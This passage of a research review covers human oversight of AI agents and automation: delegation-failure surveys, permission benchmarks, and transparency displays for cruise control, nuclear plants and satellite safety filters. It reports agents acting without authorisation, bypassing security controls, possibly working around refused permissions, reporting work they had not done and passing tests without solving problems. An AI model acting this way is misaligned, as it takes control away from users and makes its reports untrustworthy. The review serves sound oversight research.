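A narrower approval might not have saved the originals, because even one that listed the 30 recordings by name would have covered them. The software could cancel all approvals whenever the user writes a new instruction, but people who already skim approval requests would then get more of them. It could also tie each approval to a purpose, but then something would have to judge whether the purpose had changed, and that judgement could be wrong too.

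### Delegation failures and delegation regret

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied "delegation failures", in which an agent carries out a task differently from how the user expected. They used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI and found 6,623 accounts of such failures in 4,367 posts. They sorted the accounts into 23 categories and seven groups.

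| Group | Example | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | The agent runs on without making progress | 29.0% |
| Adherence | It departs from a plan the user approved | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | It reports work it has not done | 17.3% |
| Autonomy boundary | It acts outside the task or without asking | 15.7% |
| Social norms | It expresses more certainty than it should | 6.8% |
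| Exposure of information | It reveals private data | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimisation | It passes a test without solving the problem | 1.9% |

The shares show how often people post about failures, not how often failures happen, so the researchers asked 73 experienced users about the categories, with each user rating five. Before seeing any examples, only 36 could describe a specific delegation failure of their own. After reading short scenarios, far more recognised failures they had experienced. For example, 13 of 16 had seen an agent respond with excessive flattery or apology, which nobody had mentioned unprompted. How often Reddit users reported a failure was almost unrelated to how many of the 73 had experienced it.

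Users rated the failures they expected to be harder to notice as more serious. These included bypassing a security control and taking a consequential action without asking. Five of 17 users reported seeing an agent bypass a control, and one of 14 reported seeing an agent expose private information. The true figures may be higher because users can report only the failures they noticed.

Misrepresentation is a particular problem for users who learn about an agent from its own reports. One agent reported that it had updated all 15 files, but the user later found that it had left one unchanged. Someone who had read only the report would have trusted the agent more.

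When asked what they would do differently in future, users most often proposed changing their instructions (36% of the longer-term remedies). Those who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one were more likely to suggest better instructions and more manual checking. New instructions are easy to write, but they work only if the model follows them.

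Users may accept the result of an agent's work but regret that it acted without authorisation. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) call this *delegation regret*. They had 20 computer science undergraduates do five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can edit files, run commands and send messages from the user's own computer.

When the task was to draft and send an email to a professor, the students' trust in the agent averaged 3.10 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 for the other tasks. Their wish for the agent to ask first averaged 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85. All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking. One acknowledged having told it to send the email but still thought a person should review the message first, so the instruction had given the agent more authority than the student intended.

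The students were much less concerned about a task with higher stakes than about the email task. In the higher-stakes task, the agent only advised them which version of an assignment to submit, and they could check its answer before acting. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people want to be asked when an action is irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone don't make them want this. They acknowledge that the two tasks differed in several ways. The students also rated the email task as the least successful of the five, so their lower trust may partly reflect the quality of the work. None of the rating scales measured regret, which the researchers inferred from written comments.

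In a larger survey, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults about tasks in nine areas of life. Here too, in their written answers, participants often favoured letting an agent do much of the work while a person kept some involvement, oversight or the final say.

### When models stop to ask

Whether users get the final say depends partly on when the agent stops to ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested this in ten language models with 156 short scenarios. The benchmark can show whether a belief such as "it will check with me first" is likely to be true, but not what users believe about an agent, because it tests only models.

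Each scenario contains an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model chooses one of four responses. In these examples, the user has asked an agent to clean up a folder.

| Response | When it is appropriate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The agent has enough permission and information | Move a generated thumbnail to the trash |
| Ask for authorisation | The action is clear, but the user should approve it first | Delete the thumbnail permanently |
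| Request information | The agent lacks a fact that it needs | Two files have the name the user gave |
| Refuse | There is another reason not to act, such as harm | Destroy a colleague's work out of spite |

Three computer science students labelled the scenarios, and all three agreed on only 79 of them. The models matched the majority label 50.6% to 73.4% of the time. Depending on the model, they chose to act in 20% to 59% of the cases where most of the students would have held back.

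A model can score well without responding to the right things. A simple rule that Pochampally wrote to look for certain words, such as risky-sounding ones, matched the students more often than eight of the ten models did. But across 48 pairs of scenarios designed to differ in one important feature, the rule changed its answer in only nine pairs. The models were 78 to 100 percentage points less likely to act when the user had not requested the action. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference to the models' decisions, though it may have been one reason the OpenClaw students were so unhappy about the email.

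All ten models also asked the user less often when they had to do the work themselves. In a follow-up with 48 of the scenarios, they received the task and a set of simulated tools instead of a proposed action to judge. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, had asked in 47.5% of its judgements but asked in only 4.2% of the tasks. The cause is unclear because the follow-up also hid the proposed action and never mentioned permission. Even so, a model's assurance in conversation that it would check before deleting something is weak evidence that it will.

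When a model did ask, the researcher replied "Yes, go ahead with that action." This reply settled 117 of 120 simple permission requests. In another 107 questions, the model offered an alternative, asked about timing, or combined a request for permission with a request for information, and the same reply settled these much less reliably. Users who answer such a question with just "yes" may not know what they have agreed to.

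Clear rules helped a lot. When a written policy determined the right answer, the three models tested applied it with 97% to 100% accuracy. The journalist could therefore reduce her risk by writing "never delete an original without asking me", if she thinks of it before the plan changes.

### When the agent exceeds its permission

A user can know exactly what an agent is allowed to do and still fail to predict what it will do, because the agent may exceed those limits unless something keeps it within them.

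Agents do not always stay within the permissions users give them. Pochampally describes another benchmark, AuthorizationBench, with 286 tasks drawn from real cases of agents exceeding their authority. Agents built on four models acted without authorisation in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. The tasks focus on situations where agents are known to go wrong, so the rates in everyday use may be quite different. But understanding the permission would not have protected the user in any of the runs where an agent exceeded it.

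Users need to know what enforces a limit. A limit that exists only as an instruction depends on the model's compliance, while one enforced by software depends on whether the software recognises forbidden calls. Yan built a program that sorts tools into categories by their names and descriptions, and tested it on 120 tools, many of them ambiguous. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each category of action, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. A user who remembers forbidding all deletion could still lose files to a tool that the program had put in the wrong category.

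A refusal can also leave it unclear what an agent is allowed to do. One practitioner in Salerno's study was debugging with Codex in a mode where it should have asked for permission, and turned down several of its requests. After a while the requests stopped, but Codex kept working. An agent that can't use one method may legitimately look for another, and refusing access to a password file does not necessarily rule out every other way of getting the password. The practitioner could not tell whether Codex had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals.

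## How a system can show its limits and intentions during work

The practitioner who kept refusing Codex's requests could not see what it was trying next or why. A display can show what a system is doing as it works, if designers decide that operators should see this. A document read beforehand would not have helped much, because it can describe only the system's general limits.

Designers call this *transparency*, but the word has two opposite meanings. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) distinguish "seeing into" automation, where operators can observe its goals, activities and limits, from "seeing through" it, where they can work as if it were not there. Seeing through works well in a mobile phone network, where callers don't want to know which mast is carrying the call, but it is dangerous when operators must handle the automation's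 failures. Their example is MCAS, an automatic flight control function involved in the Boeing 737 MAX 8 accidents. They cite emails between its developers and the regulator as evidence that the developers meant it to run unseen.

### Showing how close the limit is

In *Model-Based Human-Centered Task Automation*, Goodrich and Boer (2003) argue that a system's limits should be easy for operators to identify and interpret. If they are, the system can run until the operator notices a problem and switches it off. Otherwise, the system has to convey its limits and clearly indicate when it stops.

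Goodrich and Boer count adaptive cruise control among the systems whose limits drivers can easily detect. Seppelt and Lee (2006) are less confident in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, because the distance to the car ahead often changes too gradually for drivers to notice at first. They designed a display that shows this change as a moving yellow shape.

Three quantities determine the shape. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second, 45 metres behind another travelling at 24.

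| Quantity | Calculation | Effect on the shape |
|---|---|---|
| Time headway | 45/30 = 1.5 seconds | Moves down as the headway shrinks |
| Closing speed | 30 − 24 = 6 metres per second | Widens as the closing speed rises |
| Time to collision | 45/6 = 7.5 seconds | Grows taller as the time shrinks |

The shape is a triangle, like a yield sign, when the driver is approaching the car ahead or matching its speed. It becomes a trapezoid when the car ahead pulls away. Dashed lines mark the limits of the automatic brakes, which can slow the car by at most 0.28 g, about a third of its full braking power. Drivers can therefore see that the car is nearing the limit before it gets there.

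Seppelt and Lee tested the display with 24 drivers in a simulator, some of whom drove without it. In heavy traffic, the car ahead sometimes braked harder than the cruise control could. In the most severe events, the car ahead braked at 0.75 g for one second. Cruise control limited to braking at 0.28 g needs about 2.7 seconds to reduce speed by the same amount.

Drivers with the display braked sooner and had no collisions, while those without it had five. The paper reports the difference in collisions as significant (p = 0.025), but its test is only approximate for so few collisions. If the display made no difference and the collisions were independent, all five would fall in the same group about one time in 16.

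The researchers also grouped the drivers' interventions by how dangerous the situation had become. Adding up the groups they associate with traffic gives these totals:

| Intervention in traffic | With the display | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Early, in a safe situation | 16 | 6 |
| Late, in an unsafe situation | 35 | 31 |

The display seems to have added early interventions without reducing the number of late ones. The late ones may still have gone better, since drivers with the display avoided collisions.

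The display did not significantly help in rain, which interfered with the radar. As the rain got heavier, the shape faded from yellow to grey, and when the radar lost the car ahead, the shape froze. Drivers seldom used the cruise control in these conditions, so the researchers recorded only 46 braking responses, too few to rule out a benefit. The display also depends on the same radar as the cruise control, so when the radar can't detect the car ahead, the display can show that something is wrong but not how close that car is.

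In Seppelt and Lee's study, each drive with cruise control could include 44 failures in 20 minutes, which gave drivers a good reason to watch the display. The results don't show whether drivers would still watch it after half an hour of reliable automation, as Volvo's test drivers had before they met their only obstacle.

They suggest that informing drivers may work better than warning them, but they compared their display with no display, not with a warning. Research published by NHTSA found that drivers could take over effectively when warned that the cruise control had exceeded its braking limit. But in severe situations, drivers braked more slowly when the warning combined a visual signal, a sound, a vibrating seat and a brake pulse.

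### Showing what the automation is doing

In a nuclear plant, much of the automation works inside individual components. An *interlock* might prevent a pump from starting while a valve is closed. An operator who presses "start" and gets no response may suspect a broken pump. If the display shows the active interlock and the closed valve, the operator knows what to do. This information is easy to compute because the control system already uses the valve's position to apply the interlock.

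*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) tested displays designed to make automation transparent. Licensed crews took part in three experiments in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the plant's control room and systems. In the first two, the displays showed what component-level automation, such as interlocks, controllers and protections, was doing. The results appeared to confirm that showing this activity improves crews' performance.

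The third experiment did not reproduce the benefit. In that experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures and took control of plant operations, and dedicated displays represented it as an agent. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore advise caution in applying the principle to automation that acts as an agent.

This may be because a crew can understand an interlock from its current state, but to understand a procedure they also need to know what has already happened, what comes next and why. A display could show all this and still leave the crew too much to follow. However, the third experiment used a different kind of display and automation, so either could explain the result.

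Other experiments have produced mixed results. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests of a widely used framework for deciding what such displays should contain. Showing more of the automation's goals, reasoning and predictions sometimes improved performance, as the framework predicts, and sometimes didn't. It had little or no effect on operators' awareness. Designers also interpreted the framework differently, so displays that were supposed to offer the same level of transparency contained different information.

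The National Academies committee is more positive about transparency. It cites a review of 15 studies by Wickens and others that found significant support for it, and an experiment by Mercado and others in which people accepted or rejected an agent's advice. Adding the agent's reasoning to the display raised correct acceptance by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding the agent's uncertainty as well mainly helped people reject bad advice, raising correct rejection by another 14% but correct acceptance by only 2%.

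### When the machine estimates its own chances

A system can estimate its chance of success from past cases. Suppose the boat classifier gave 200 test images a confidence score of about 0.9 and labelled 180 of them correctly. Since 180/200 = 0.9, the score is well *calibrated*, meaning it matches the actual success rate. A planner can instead simulate its plan many times with different winds and target positions. If the drones finish on time in 870 of 1,000 simulations, their estimated chance of success is 0.87.

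Both estimates assume that the real task resembles the tests or simulations. Suppose the classifier's training and test images included no fog. It might still give foggy images a score of 0.9 but label only 60% of them correctly. If a correct label earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, the operator expects to gain 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 points per label but loses 1 point, because 0.6 − 0.4 × 4 = −1. Similarly, if ice slows a drone but the simulations assume full speed, the planner's estimate stays at 0.87 even if the drone cannot arrive on time.

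Designers can add a check for unfamiliar conditions, for example by measuring how much a new image differs from the training images. But the check can miss a problem such as fog, which may change the image in ways the check doesn't measure. The National Academies committee calls for research on how to help people recognise that a system is near its limits when the system can't detect this itself.

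It is easier to require a system to show its limits than to build one that does. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) classifies 361 requirements from technical standards, reports and research papers. In one of its example scenarios, a decision aid notifies the operator when it has too little data to make a recommendation. To do that, the aid needs a reliable test of how much data is enough.

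Experiments on showing operators these estimates have had mixed results. According to the National Academies committee, Stowers and others found that adding uncertainty information improved performance. Kunze and others found that it helped people take over from the system but increased their workload. Several studies found no increase in trust, but this does not necessarily mean the displays failed, because an accurate display of low confidence should reduce trust.

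Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested two kinds of information in a simulated ship collision-avoidance task. In one experiment, instructions given beforehand explained which features of the situation the decision aid used. Participants followed the aid more and performed better. In the other, the aid showed a confidence estimate with each recommendation, but this did not help.

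### Constraints that the operator can set

A system and its operator can also share explicit constraints on what the system must do or avoid. STARS, a research programme at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, uses such constraints for satellites that inspect other spacecraft. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a neural network chooses how the satellite should move and a separate safety filter checks each command, modifying only the unsafe ones.

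One version of the filter represents each constraint as a function h(x), where x is the state of the satellite and h is zero or more when the satellite satisfies the constraint. The filter then selects the command closest to the network's choice that meets this condition:

(rate of change of h) + α(h) ≥ 0

The function α grows with h, so the satellite may approach a limit quickly from far away but must slow down as it gets near.

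Suppose the satellite must stay at least 50 metres from another spacecraft. If d is the distance between them in metres, then h = d − 50. For simplicity, let the network set the approach speed v directly, and let α(h) = 0.1h. Approaching at speed v reduces h by v each second, so the condition becomes −v + 0.1(d − 50) ≥ 0, or

v ≤ 0.1(d − 50).

At a distance of 80 metres, the highest permitted speed is 3 metres per second. If the network outputs 5, the filter reduces it to 3. If the operator raises the minimum distance to 60 metres, the highest permitted speed falls to 2. An operator can predict these limits without knowing how the network computes its output.

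In the prototype interface, operators can rank the constraints, set their values and turn them on or off. A proposed timeline shows when and why the filter changed a command. The team also wanted operators to be able to reweight the mission's goals during the flight, as they could with the OPS-USERS planner, but the method was not mature enough. Instead, operators see the path that each of several networks would produce and choose one. The networks are trained in advance with different priorities, such as saving fuel.

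A constraint can record an order that would otherwise exist only in the operator's memory. A setting that prohibited destroying anything might have stopped the three OPS-USERS participants who made forbidden attacks. But someone has to remove the constraint when the order changes, and an operator who turns one off for a single manoeuvre may forget to turn it back on. A satellite can also satisfy every constraint and still inspect the wrong part of the spacecraft.

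The filter can also hide how the network behaves. Hobbs and colleagues found that networks trained with a filter could come to depend on it in risky situations, unless training penalised them each time the filter intervened. An operator who saw only safe movements might wrongly conclude that the network was producing them without the filter's help. The timeline could correct this impression, but nobody has yet shown that it does. Members of the US Space Force helped refine the interface, and the team left studies of its effect on operators to future work.

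### Plays, inferred goals and shared records

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed that operators direct automation with predefined "plays", like those a sports team practises. A play combines a goal with a pattern of actions for reaching it. The operator chooses the play and can specify some details and leave the rest to the automation. For example, a "search and follow" play might send two boats to an area, have one follow any target they find, and keep the other searching. An operator who knows the play can predict what both boats will do when a target appears.

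In experiments by Parasuraman and others, participants directed simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. They did better when they could use both plays and manual control, although their workload rose slightly. Plays are less useful in situations their designers did not foresee. For example, if the two boats find three targets, the play needs a rule for choosing among them, and the operator needs to know that rule.

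A machine can also infer a person's new goal from their actions. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for a robot that helps someone cook but doesn't know which of 30 recipes the person has chosen. The robot has many possible sequences of steps for each recipe, and it keeps track of several sets of the person's past actions that might belong to the current one. If none of these sets fits any recipe once the latest action is added, the robot concludes that the goal has changed. It then looks for earlier actions, such as fetching fruit, that could also be part of a new recipe.

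The robot also tries to make the person's goal easier to recognise by doing steps that many recipes share and leaving the more distinctive ones to the person. For example, smoothies and parfaits both use yogurt, so if the robot fetches it, the person's next step may show which one they are making.

Ghose and colleagues tested the method on simulated people making all 870 possible switches from one recipe to another. It recognised new goals faster than three other methods. In a demonstration with a real robot, one of the researchers started making a smoothie, then switched to a parfait. The robot detected the change when the researcher put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender.

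This doesn't show how the method would work with people who don't know how it infers their goals. The method also requires a complete list of possible goals, and the person and robot have to take turns. The robot doesn't announce what it has inferred, so a mistaken inference could leave the person wondering why it has stopped helping with the smoothie. For the operator, an unannounced change of goal is much like an unannounced change of mode. Displaying the inferred goal and letting the person correct it would avoid some of this confusion.

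In *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) propose a lasting record of goals that people and AI systems can both consult. The record would connect each task to its broader purpose and distinguish goals a person has endorsed from those the system has only inferred. People could revise it as their goals changed.

Such a record could have tied the journalist's permission to delete recordings to a purpose, but she would still have had to record the new goal or confirm the system's guess.

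Neither people nor machines can reliably complete the record alone. Molinaro and colleagues cite research by Bond and others in which people often left out objectives they later recognised as important. A system could suggest missing goals, but it can't detect all of a person's priorities, and collecting more evidence about them could threaten privacy. Molinaro and colleagues also cite a study in which people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on equally relevant, better-worded goals from an AI. The complete record is still a proposal, and the paper reports no user tests of it.

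### When operators have no time to look

Organisations often automate a task because the operator has too much to do. Reading explanations of the automation may use up some of the time it was meant to save, and the most important explanation may appear when the operator is busiest. Kunze and others found that uncertainty information increased workload, but the National Academies committee cites five studies in which more transparency did not increase perceived workload. These ratings may miss brief periods of overload, and a few seconds of overload can be enough to cause an accident.

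Operators can get some information about a system's limits and intentions before or after the task. Suppose an operator and an unmanned boat have an agreed plan in which the boat travels until 10:00, searches until 11:00, and then follows any target it has found or returns to port. At 10:40, the operator knows what the boat should be doing, why, and what it will do next, so the boat only has to report departures from the plan. After the mission, the operator can study the reasons for any departures and use that knowledge next time.

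The National Academies committee treats the question of when to give operators information about a system as open. Some researchers expect operators to need more live information when systems learn, because the operators' mental models will go out of date. Others, including Miller, argue that people in demanding military operations will be too busy to use live information, so they should learn about the system in training, planning and debriefing. Pharmer and colleagues' results fit the second view, since instructions helped and live confidence estimates didn't. But the two experiments gave participants different information, so they don't show that timing made the difference.

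Goals, standing constraints and general limits can often be explained in advance, but a blocked sensor or a shrinking gap to the car ahead can only be shown as it happens. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, recommend displays that appear only when needed for simple, predictable situations, and permanent, continuous displays for complex, uncertain ones. They based this advice on 120 articles and feedback from practitioners, not on a test of how operators perform with each kind of display.

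A display that appears only when needed requires less attention, but its designers have to predict when the operator will need it. A permanent display can reveal problems the designers did not foresee, if the operator is looking at it. Even then, the operator may miss them, as Sarter and Woods found when pilots overlooked the missing glideslope symbols.
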